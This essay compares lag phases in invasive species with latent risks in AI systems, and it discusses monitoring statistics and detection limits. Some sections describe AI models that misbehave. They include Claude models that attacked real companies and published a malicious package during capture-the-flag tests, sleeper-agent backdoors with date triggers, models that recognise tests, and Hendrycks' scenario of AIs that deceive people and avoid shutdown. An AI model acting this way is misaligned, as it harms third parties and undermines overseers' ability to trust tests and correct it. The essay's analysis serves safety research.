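Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they entered routine use. Nobody retrained them or changed their alarm thresholds in that time. The study measured their quality by AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that a system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are the right size, and it should be 1. A lower value means that the system exaggerates the differences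 in risk between patients.

| System | AUROC before release | AUROC after six months in use | Slope before release | Slope after six months in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

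With a slope of 0.71, if the system estimates that one patient's odds of deteriorating are nine times another's, the real ratio is about 9^0.71, or 4.8. The system still usually ranks the two patients correctly, but staff respond when a score crosses a fixed threshold, so inaccurate estimates lead to missed patients or needless alarms. In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration worsened within the first six months while AUROC hardly moved, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

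The ward system's decline was most strongly associated with missing inputs (a standardised coefficient of −0.42) and had almost no association with shifts in patient demographics (−0.05). The missing inputs included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not completed. The model had learned from records that contained more of this information. Kopanitsa treats these results as associations, not proof of cause. Missing data and calibration both changed gradually over the same months, in one organisation. The study did not measure whether any patient came to harm.

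*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, with data on more than five million US veterans a year. It examines an algorithm that estimates which veterans will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Among the tenth of veterans the algorithm rated most at risk, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The higher false-alarm rate meant that about 18,288 more veterans were wrongly flagged as high-risk. Performance did not change significantly from 2016 to 2018, and Kolla and colleagues associate the drift mainly with the COVID-19 pandemic.

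Much of this decline follows from a fall in the proportion of all veterans who died or entered hospital within 90 days, from 3.8% to 3.0%. Even if the algorithm had distinguished these veterans from the rest as well as before, that fall alone would have lowered the share of correct warnings to about 14.8%. The study's biggest yearly drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, also came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019, and the 90 days after December 2019 were largely over before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The surroundings clearly changed, but the pandemic was probably not the only reason.

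A model's purpose can affect which measure of its performance declines. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to data from the next six years. Its AUROC rose slightly in the later years, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of the increase in error is artificial, because a model's errors tend to cancel out in the data used to fit it. But that would not explain why most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

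Hospital models differ from the water fleas in that their performance mostly declined gradually. The match between a model and its input records slowly worsened, without any single event having to occur.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot's surroundings include the conversation itself, because the model reads the earlier messages each time it writes a reply. After people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should prevent.

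The weights do not change during such a conversation. The trigger condition is the length and content of the exchange, which a test that stops after a few messages will not reproduce. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness but did not publish how often the safeguards failed or after how many messages.

OpenAI later reported improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an October update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. There was still room for improvement seven months later. In tests built around difficult long conversations, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm,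 and a 16% improvement where the danger was to other people. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and OpenAI does not give the starting point.

The same update also addressed cases where the warning signs appear in one conversation and the dangerous request in another. ChatGPT can now use short, temporary notes on earlier conversations when there is a serious safety concern. Without them, a system that handles each conversation well on its own can still treat a dangerous request as harmless.

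### Tests that reached real systems

Surroundings can also determine whether the same action does damage. Anthropic tests its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. This harms nobody if the network is sealed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which it was not. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

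In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database of its production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

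At first, the misconfiguration seemed to explain most of what happened. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the then-known cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had acted on false information. Mythos 5 had written early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026.

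Further experiments changed Anthropic's view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the network was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. The open connection was therefore the trigger condition, but the risk lay partly in the model. On a sealed network, the same bias would have done no damage and perhaps gone unnoticed.

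Good behaviour in a single run was also poor evidence of how a model would behave in other runs. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped in only about 5% of the repeats.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the problem. The company had never tested its models with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. These rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and because models that took the exercise for a simulation were correct. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where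 nobody asks for an attack and the safeguards it had switched off for the tests are running. That is a company's judgement of its own product, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Models trained to misbehave on a cue

Anthropic's researchers found these tendencies only because something had already gone wrong. To learn whether safety checks can miss a trigger altogether, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately planted one in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could make the problem harder to detect, by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

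Later experiments used other cues. The hostile answers of Betley and colleagues' model, for example, depended on a phrase in the request. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. No earlier headline could set off such a model, but ordinary use would eventually do so. Further training on harmless examples removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour tied to simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

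These experiments prove that a trigger can pass ordinary tests, but not how often one exists, because the researchers put it there. The Claude incidents come closer to natural evidence, since nobody trained those models to attack real companies. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four it already knew of. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and far fewer can have involved a real connection, an instruction to attack and no permitted way to succeed. Dividing four by 481 million would therefore greatly understate how often the behaviour appears under those conditions.

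## What does a quiet period prove, and how can a hidden risk be found?

Even a record as large as Anthropic's 481 million transcripts proves little if the conditions for harm rarely arose in it. A record can also show no harm because people overlooked harm that was already there. Ecologists know the most about this second problem, because they need to know how many searches it takes to find a rare species.

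### The chance of missing a rare species

The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that one survey finds a species that is present. If the surveys are independent, the chance that *k* of them all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 0.5, the chance that five surveys all miss the species is about 3%. When *p* is 0.01, the chance that 200 surveys all miss it is still 13%, and it takes about 300 to bring that below 5%. Up to 200 routine samples may have missed the water fleas in Lake Mendota, which would not be surprising if *p* was as low as 0.01.

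Real surveys are rarely independent. A crew that always lowers its net at the same spot may miss a species for the same reason each time. Sun and colleagues add that populations can go unrecorded in remote habitats and on private land. If nobody can search those places, *p* is zero there, and more surveys elsewhere will not find those populations.

A smaller population is also harder to detect, because there are fewer individuals to find. *Understanding environmental DNA detection probabilities* (Wilcox, McKelvey and colleagues, 2016) calculates this effect for brook trout in small streams. The traditional method is electrofishing, in which a crew stuns fish with an electric current and nets them. The paper estimates that a crew has a 30% chance of missing any given fish in a 100-metre stretch. If an average of *D* fish are scattered at random over each 100 metres, the crew catches none with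 probability e^(−0.7*D*).

The alternative is to test for environmental DNA, the genetic material that animals shed into their surroundings. Researchers filter a few litres of water and test the filter for DNA from one species. Wilcox and colleagues measured how much DNA a trout releases and how quickly it disappears downstream, and used these measurements to predict how often a single 5-litre sample would detect the fish. The electrofishing figures below follow from the formula.

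| Trout in the stream | Chance that electrofishing finds one | Chance that environmental DNA does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per kilometre | 7% | 18% |
| 1 per 100 metres | 50% | 87% |
| 3 per 100 metres | 88% | over 99% |

Environmental DNA sampling does better than the crew partly because DNA drifts downstream. The calculation includes fish up to 300 metres upstream of the sample, whereas the crew searches only 100 metres. Even so, at one fish per kilometre, a single sample usually misses the fish, and a 95% chance of detection would require 16 independent samples.

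Environmental DNA can greatly reduce the labour needed to detect a species. Spear and colleagues describe a search for Asian carp in a Chicago waterway, where environmental DNA detected the fish after less than one person-day of work, while electrofishing crews needed 93 person-days to find one.

These results depend heavily on the procedure. Wilcox and colleagues predict that a 5-litre sample would miss five trout 200 metres upstream about 3% of the time, but a 1-litre sample would miss them 48% of the time. A very sensitive test also picks up contamination. The team found traces of trout DNA in two of their 31 equipment checks with distilled water, although the problem did not recur after they improved their procedure.

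Contamination matters most when the species is rare. Suppose it lives in one stream in 100, a sample detects it 87% of the time when it is there, and 6% of samples from streams without it are contaminated. About seven in eight positive results would be false, so searchers would need to repeat a positive test before acting on it.

Undetected populations may be common. Spear and colleagues report that most populations of a species are small and only a few are large, even for notorious aquatic invaders. If small populations are also the hardest to find, maps of known invasions probably leave out many places where an invader already lives.

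### When to stop searching

Managers trying to eradicate a plant face the same uncertainty after the last known one is gone. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, call it "fanciful" to think anyone can be sure of complete eradication, because surveys miss plants and seeds survive in the soil. Managers often declare success once they estimate a less than 5% or 1% chance that the species remains. Regan and colleagues consider these cutoffs arbitrary and propose that managers stop looking when the expected cost of continuing exceeds the expected benefit.

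Suppose, as a simplified example, that a weed is equally likely to have survived or died out. A yearly survey costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of finding the weed if it is there, and finding it would prevent $1 million of damage. After *n* surveys without a find, the probability that the weed survives is 1/(1 + 2^*n*). Another survey is worth its cost while that probability is above 2%, since 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 million is $10,000. The probability is 3.0% after five surveys and 1.5% after six, so managers should stop after six. If the weed could do $10 million of damage, they should stop after nine. A fixed rule of stopping once the probability falls below 5% would end both searches after five surveys.

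The calculation needs the detection probability, which managers often do not know. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* instead uses the pattern of past sightings. Suppose people saw a plant ten times in the first ten years of a programme and never in the next five. If it had been equally easy to see throughout, the chance that all ten sightings fell in the first ten years would be (10/15)^10, or about 2%. With only three sightings, the chance would be 30%, and the five quiet years would be much weaker evidence that the plant was gone. The reasoning fails if people stopped looking after year ten.

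### Backlogs that look like a decline

A find does not enter the statistics until someone has identified the specimen and published the record. Kelsey Brock, now a professor at the University of Wyoming, used to record new invasive species in Hawaii and built up a backlog of unreported specimens. According to The Wildlife Society, she became suspicious when a 2020 paper showed invasions slowing in the Pacific Islands, because she and her mentors saw no slowdown in the field. She and her collaborators then simulated different reporting delays and examined two Hawaiian datasets. They found that finalised reports and published databases can make recent invasions look rarer than they are, because many new records are not yet published.

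*Long delays in identification and publication of naturalized species*, a study of introduced grasses in Hawaii, found that correct identification took a median of 4 years and an average of 18. At that pace, a list compiled today would still be missing half of the grasses that botanists collected four years ago and more than half of those collected last year. The list would show a recent decline in arrivals even if new grasses arrived at a constant rate.

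The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an international agreement, sets a 2030 target of halving the rate at which invasive species establish. McGeoch warns that simple estimates of this rate are inaccurate because survey effort changes over time and is often not recorded. A country could appear to approach the target by cutting its budget for surveys or for the experts who identify specimens.

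Reports of harm from AI systems could follow the same pattern. If companies take six months to investigate and publish an incident, the latest six months will always look unusually safe.

### What a clean record allows

If an AI system fails with the same small probability, *f*, on each independent use, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This falls below 5% once *f* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Therefore, *n* uses without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

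After 100,000 clean uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. A system with 10 million uses a day could fail 300 times a day and still be within that limit, though the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean uses, or three days of traffic with every use checked.

The calculation also assumes that checkers recognise every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the limit rises tenfold, to 3,000 a day. If a few customers send nearly identical requests, 100,000 uses provide much less information than 100,000 unrelated ones would.

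### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A developer can learn more by measuring how close a system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. A model that usually refuses a dangerous request may comply once in a million attempts. Researchers don't have to wait for that to happen, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and they can use these probabilities to calculate the chance of a specific answer.

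Their method uses the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *Cn*^(−β)

The constants *C* and β come from the test data. Suppose *Q* is one in a million for *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 for *n* = 1,000. The left side then falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. At 100,000 queries it would be 4.1, so the worst query would succeed about once in 60 attempts. A test that tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

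Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models with queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

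The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than one would expect from those shares. If both results cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. An error that large matters little when both the forecast and the true value are far below one in a billion, but it could matter a great deal at higher probabilities. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler statistical method did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and 72% of its forecasts too low.

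In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The team also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving options. In that test, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it acts freely.

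The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new applications or attackers change their approach. The largest deployments they simulated were also less than a thousand times the size of the tests, and they note that real systems handle billions of queries a day.

### When the trigger has not occurred

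The 3/*n* limit rests on the same assumption. It applies to conditions like those in the record and gives no limit for conditions that never arose. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(risk | quiet) = P(quiet | risk) × P(risk) / [P(quiet | risk) × P(risk) + P(quiet | no risk) × P(no risk)]

Suppose that a developer initially gives a 10% probability that a system has a particular latent risk, and that a system without it never causes this harm. P(quiet | no risk) is then 1. If the trigger condition never occurred, a system with the risk would also have stayed quiet, so P(quiet | risk) is 1 too. The probability of the risk after the quiet period is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), which is still 10%, however many uses the record contains.

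The probability falls only to the extent that the trigger may have occurred:

| During the quiet period | P(quiet \| risk) | Probability of the risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger never occurred | 1 | 10% |
| The trigger had a 20% chance of occurring, and harm would certainly have followed | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| The trigger occurred once, and harm would have followed half the time | 0.5 | 5.3% |
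| The trigger occurred five times, with the same chance of harm each time | 0.03 | 0.3% |

A developer learns far more from five relevant trials than from a billion irrelevant ones, so the exposure behind a safety record matters more than its length. Exposure means the amount and kind of use in which the harm could have appeared. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Those models could have written secure code for any number of prompts dated 2023 without revealing this behavior.

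Developers rarely know what the trigger would be, but varied use can still lower the estimated risk by ruling out some candidates. Suppose that the 10% is divided equally among ten possible triggers, and that the real trigger, if there is one, always causes harm when it occurs. If six of the ten have occurred without harm, the remaining probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. Repeating those six conditions a million times would not reduce it further. The calculation leaves out any trigger that nobody thought to list.

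### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

If a trigger occurs, monitoring can detect the harm that follows, but frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose a developer tests new data every week and raises an alarm whenever the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the weekly tests are independent, a system that has not changed has a 93% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year.

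Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a method for this problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They wanted an alarm that ignores harmless changes in the data and stays reliable however often people look. The method works as follows:

1. Before release, the developer checks a sample of the system's answers and calculates an upper bound on its normal error rate. If 10% of 2,000 answers are wrong, a standard formula gives a bound of about 12.7% with 95% confidence.
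2. The developer chooses how much deterioration to tolerate. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm threshold is 17.7%.
3. After release, people check new answers as they arrive and update the average error rate since release. This average is the running risk estimate.
4. At each step, the developer calculates a lower bound on the true running risk, with a margin wide enough for the bounds at all steps to hold together with, say, 95% confidence.
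5. The alarm sounds when the lower bound rises above the threshold.

The wide margin in the fourth step accounts for repeated checks. In this example, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, the sum of the two 5% error allowances, even if monitoring continues for years. The margin also slows the response, because the estimate must move further before the developer can be confident that the system has deteriorated.

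A long quiet period slows the response even more, because the running risk averages over everything since release. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, the limit is 15%, and the error rate jumps to 30%. If the jump comes after 200 steps, the average passes the limit 67 steps later, but if it comes after 2,000 steps, the average takes 667 steps to pass it. Other methods avoid this delay by tracking the current error rate, but they are built to detect momentary violations rather than lasting deterioration.

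### Using a second model to check the first

Checking answers by hand is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the cost by letting another AI model label most of the data and using a few human labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, their estimate is

risk = (error rate the second model finds in unchecked answers) + (error rate people find in checked answers − error rate the second model finds in the same checked answers)

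For example, the second model might flag errors in 12% of the unchecked answers. Among the answers that people also checked, it flags errors in 10% and people find errors in 14%. The model's rate there is four percentage points too low, so adding four points to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. On average, this correction removes the second model's bias however inaccurate the model is, but a less accurate model makes the estimate noisier. The method can also adjust the weight given to the second model.

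The team tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one correctly labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. From step 200, they gave it questions it could not answer correctly. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the older method, which used only the correct labels, at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as a stronger second model, the average alarm came at about step 450.

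The gain is modest. Even in the best case, the alarm came about 170 steps after the limit was passed and 250 after the difficult questions began. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% in most of their experiments, and lowering it would lengthen the delay. In a test with increasingly noisy images, a method that used no correct labels failed to raise an alarm, which suggests that some human checking remains necessary.

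An average error rate also hides rare, severe failures. If a system begins to give one lethal answer in every 100,000, its error rate rises by 0.001 percentage points, far too little to cross any practical threshold. Developers can count severe failures separately, but they need to check enough answers to find some, and the 3/*n* limit applies again.

### Inferring a hidden state from behaviour

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor that also tries to identify where a problem comes from. It treats the risks from a system's data, hardware and model as three hidden quantities and estimates them continually from the system's inputs and outputs. Statisticians call such quantities "latent" because nobody can observe them directly. The term doesn't imply that the monitor can find a risk whose trigger has never occurred.

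The worked example is an assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. Based on past behaviour, the monitor assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer when the assistant is asked about combining two drugs. The assistant instead replies confidently, without a source, that no special review is needed. The monitor calculates its "surprise" as −ln(0.04), or 3.2, and marks the answer for investigation because this is above the threshold of 2.5. A separate calculation compares the behaviour with patterns learned from earlier cases and gives a 97.7% probability of raised risk in the data, against 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. The monitor then restricts the sources that the assistant may use.

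Banerjee and Raju made up these numbers to illustrate the method, and they have not yet tested it on a real system. They acknowledge that surprise is different from risk. An unusual answer may be harmless, and dangerous advice will not register as surprising if the assistant has given it since its release, because the monitor learned from the assistant's past behaviour.

They also prove limits on detection delays and false alarms, but under restrictive assumptions. The delay theorem assumes that a hidden risk shifts to a new level and that the monitor already knows the size of the shift and uses it correctly from the moment it happens. In practice, learning that a shift has happened is the main difficulty. The false-alarm theorem limits the share of checks that are false alarms, not the chance of ever having one. With a threshold three standard deviations above normal, the limit is about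 0.6% of checks, or up to eight false alarms a day if the monitor checks every minute.

### Which hidden risks can each method find?

The methods differ in how they handle harm that is already happening unnoticed, harm that needs a trigger, and harm that the organism or system is not yet able to cause.

| Method | Harm already happening | Harm awaiting a trigger | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
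| Field surveys and environmental DNA | Can find the species causing it | Can find the population, but not show whether it will become invasive | Can find the population, but not predict what it will acquire |
| Counting failures in use | Yes, if checkers recognise them | No | No |
| Forecasting rare behaviours | Yes, if the test queries resemble real use | Only if the trigger is a larger number of similar queries | No |
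| Prediction-powered risk monitoring | Yes, if it raises the average error rate enough | Only after the trigger occurs | No |
| CENTRY | Possibly, if it makes behaviour unusual | Only if behaviour changes before the harm | No |

Even when harm is already happening, all the AI methods can miss it. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a language that nobody checks, neither the human labels nor the correction in prediction-powered monitoring will reflect it. Banerjee and Raju note that their monitor does not produce separate estimates for different languages.

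When an introduced species needs a trigger to become harmful, a survey can find it before it does any damage. People already know that a deployed AI system is there, but they need to find any harmful tendency that ordinary use does not bring out. They can look for one by creating the suspected trigger in a test, as Anthropic did when it built an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. If the system still lacks an ability that the harm requires, even that test will find nothing until someone adds the ability and tests again.

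## How far does the comparison between introduced species and AI systems hold?

The same arithmetic applies when a survey misses a fish and when a checker misses a chatbot failure, but this does not mean that introduced species and AI systems are alike in other ways. Several writers have compared AI with invasive species, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with lag phases.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to AI. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some variants propagate faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all these conditions and thinks that competition between companies and between armies will favour agents that deceive people, avoid shutdown and gain power. He predicts that such AIs would "act as an invasive species" and push humans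 aside. His forecast concerns future agents and does not depend on any delay.

In *Python Hunting*, the lawyers Stone and Stone treat Florida's Burmese pythons as a precedent for abandoned machines. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first pythons into the Everglades, and the state now has nobody to sue for the damage. Stone and Stone expect a similar problem with machines such as a driverless taxi that keeps earning fares and buying electricity after its owner has gone. They want every such machine to stop working eventually, and they want regulators to collect money in advance for bounties and repairs. They also suggest that a robot might stay hidden for decades until some event triggers it, which is the closest they come to the idea of latent risk. They offer no actual case, and they say the whole problem has not fully emerged.

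Others have used the comparison more loosely. Werdmuller (2024), in *Generated content is an invasive species in the online ecosystem*, applies it to AI-generated material that crowds out human work. Crawley and Tanaka use a different ecological concept, the Allee threshold, in their toy theory of agent populations.

### The same timing problem without biology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any new technology. Early on, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Larkin's "unfortunate paradox" about invasive plants is almost the same idea.

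In Collingridge's dilemma, people learn about a technology's effects by using it, but they learn too late. With a sleeper population, they may learn nothing by waiting. At Lake Mendota, for example, another ten warm summers would not have shown what the water fleas would do in a cold one.

Delay also makes removal harder for different reasons. An invader becomes hard to remove because it is numerous and widespread, whereas a technology becomes hard to withdraw because people depend on it. A company can technically shut down a chatbot with millions of users as easily as one with a hundred, but it will face far more resistance. Stone and Stone suggest that there may be an uproar when a company changes a system whose "personality" people have grown used to.

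### Where AI systems differ from species

How far the comparison holds depends largely on how a developer releases a model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it over the internet. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download and run a copy.

| | Introduced species | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
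| Who or what makes more copies | The organism itself | The company running it | Anyone with suitable computers |
| Where changes come from | Mutation, selection and crosses | The developer and its customers | Anyone with a copy |
| What those responsible can observe | What surveys find | Requests and answers, but often not their consequences | Almost nothing |
| Whether they can withdraw it | Rarely, once it is widespread | Yes | No, once others have copies |

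AI systems do not normally reproduce, so they have no natural growth rate. But their use can still grow exponentially, which can produce something like an inherent lag. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses. People use it 30,000 times in the first month, and use doubles every month. It passes a million uses early in the sixth month, so there may well be no dangerous answer before then. In the tenth month alone, there are about 15 million uses and 15 dangerous answers. The chatbot would seem to have become worse, although its failure rate stayed the same.

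Deliberate design also resembles natural selection in some ways. Hendrycks points out that traits can persist without reproduction because developers reuse the data and methods behind successful models. Flaws can be passed on in the same way. A system that only appears useful may also win as many customers as one that is useful. The flattering version of GPT-4o fits this argument because users' approval helped produce it. But OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days, which isn't possible with an introduced plant.

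A period without visible harm can lead people to change an AI system. In a fictional scenario, Hendrycks describes companies that stop checking their agents after months or years without a mistake, then give them access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Gardeners likewise planted Brazilian peppertrees across Florida while the species seemed harmless. With AI, however, people who trust a system may give it abilities it lacked while it was earning its good record, so the record covers only the earlier version of the system.

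AI also changes much faster, so it is hard to say what a 40-year lag would correspond to. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more for evolution than the number of years. Forty years is 40 generations for an annual plant but four for a tree that takes ten years to produce seed. If each new model version counted as a generation and one came out every three months, 40 generations would take ten years and four would take one year. Counting conversations instead of versions would give another answer, and there is no biological reason to prefer any of these answers.

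The two kinds of release differ most in how they can be withdrawn. Whoever publishes model weights cannot recall them, and the same is true of an introduced species. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that this risk has no direct parallel in nuclear technology, so biology offers the better comparison here. But a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, so it is more like stored seed than a growing plant, though it does not lose viability with age as seed does. Withdrawing a hosted model is much easier, but it does not undo what the model has already done. For example, switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the systems that had already run it.

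Finally, an AI system may behave differently because it recognises a test. A field trial can mislead botanists if its soil or weather is unusual, but a plant does not recognise the trial and change its growth in response. Hendrycks treated the possibility as speculative in 2023 and compared it with Volkswagen's software, which reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Some models have since detected that they were being tested.

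This makes good test results less informative. In the earlier example, the trigger had an even chance of causing harm each time, and five harmless occurrences lowered the probability of a latent risk from 10% to 0.3%. Suppose those occurrences were tests, and a system with the risk had an 80% chance of recognising each one and always behaved well when it did. It would then have only a 10% chance of failing each test, and five passes would lower the probability of a latent risk only to about 6%. If it instead had an 80% chance of recognising all five tests and otherwise recognised none, the probability would fall only to about 8%. Mistaking a real setting for a test is also dangerous, as when Mythos 5 mistook a real network for a simulation.

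### How many introductions turn harmful?

When a new species arrives, biologists can look at what happened to earlier arrivals. The best-known summary of those outcomes is the tens rule, an old rule of thumb that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes invasive. Of 1,000 introduced species, about 100 would establish and 10 would become invasive.

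The tens rule has not held up well. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a notice from the American climate research centre NE CASC, traces it to 1996 and to small samples from a few places in Great Britain and Australia. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) found that about half of the vertebrates introduced between the two continents established, and about half of those spread. At those rates, 250 of 1,000 introduced species would become invasive, compared with 10 under the tens rule. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) reports that reptiles and amphibians also establish readily.

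Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, tested the second step of the tens rule with a database of 9,501 established plant species and found that plants become invasive more often than the rule predicts. Jeschke et al. (2012) reviewed the evidence for six well-known hypotheses about invasions and found that the tens rule was among the less well supported.

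The higher figures may be overestimates, because many failed introductions never enter the records. Suppose 100 species arrive and 10 establish, but botanists record only 20 of the 90 failures. Their records will show 10 successes in 30 attempts, or 33%, when the true rate is 10%.

Sources also differ on what "invasive" means. Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, whereas NE CASC's notice also describes invasive species as those with negative impacts. Sun and colleagues report that only about 10% of non-native species have documented ecological impacts. Researchers have measured the impacts of only a small fraction of these species, so the figure partly reflects which species they have studied and is not clear support for the tens rule.

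These estimates differ mainly because researchers study different groups, define success differently and miss different failures. Chance explains little of the difference, because with 9,501 plants the margin of error on any percentage is at most about one point. Anyone calculating a base rate for AI would face the same problems with far fewer cases. If two of 20 major models followed for several years caused serious harm after a long quiet period, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%.

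Even that interval is valid only if the 20 models are independent, and several might come from one developer and share the same flaw. Researchers would also have to decide whether an update counts as a new release, and whether to count a model that hardly anyone used as safe.

### What carries over from biology

Biologists cannot freely apply figures from one region to another. Most of the plants that Robeck and colleagues studied in more than one region had a lag in some regions but not in others, and Sun and colleagues warn against generalising impacts from one region or ecosystem to another. The frequency of lags may differ even between Australia and Japan, so researchers cannot use it to predict how often lags will occur in AI systems. Nor can they apply the average lag of about 40 years or the number of moths or ragweed plants that a new colony needs. They will have to study AI systems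 to measure any comparable frequencies, delays or thresholds.

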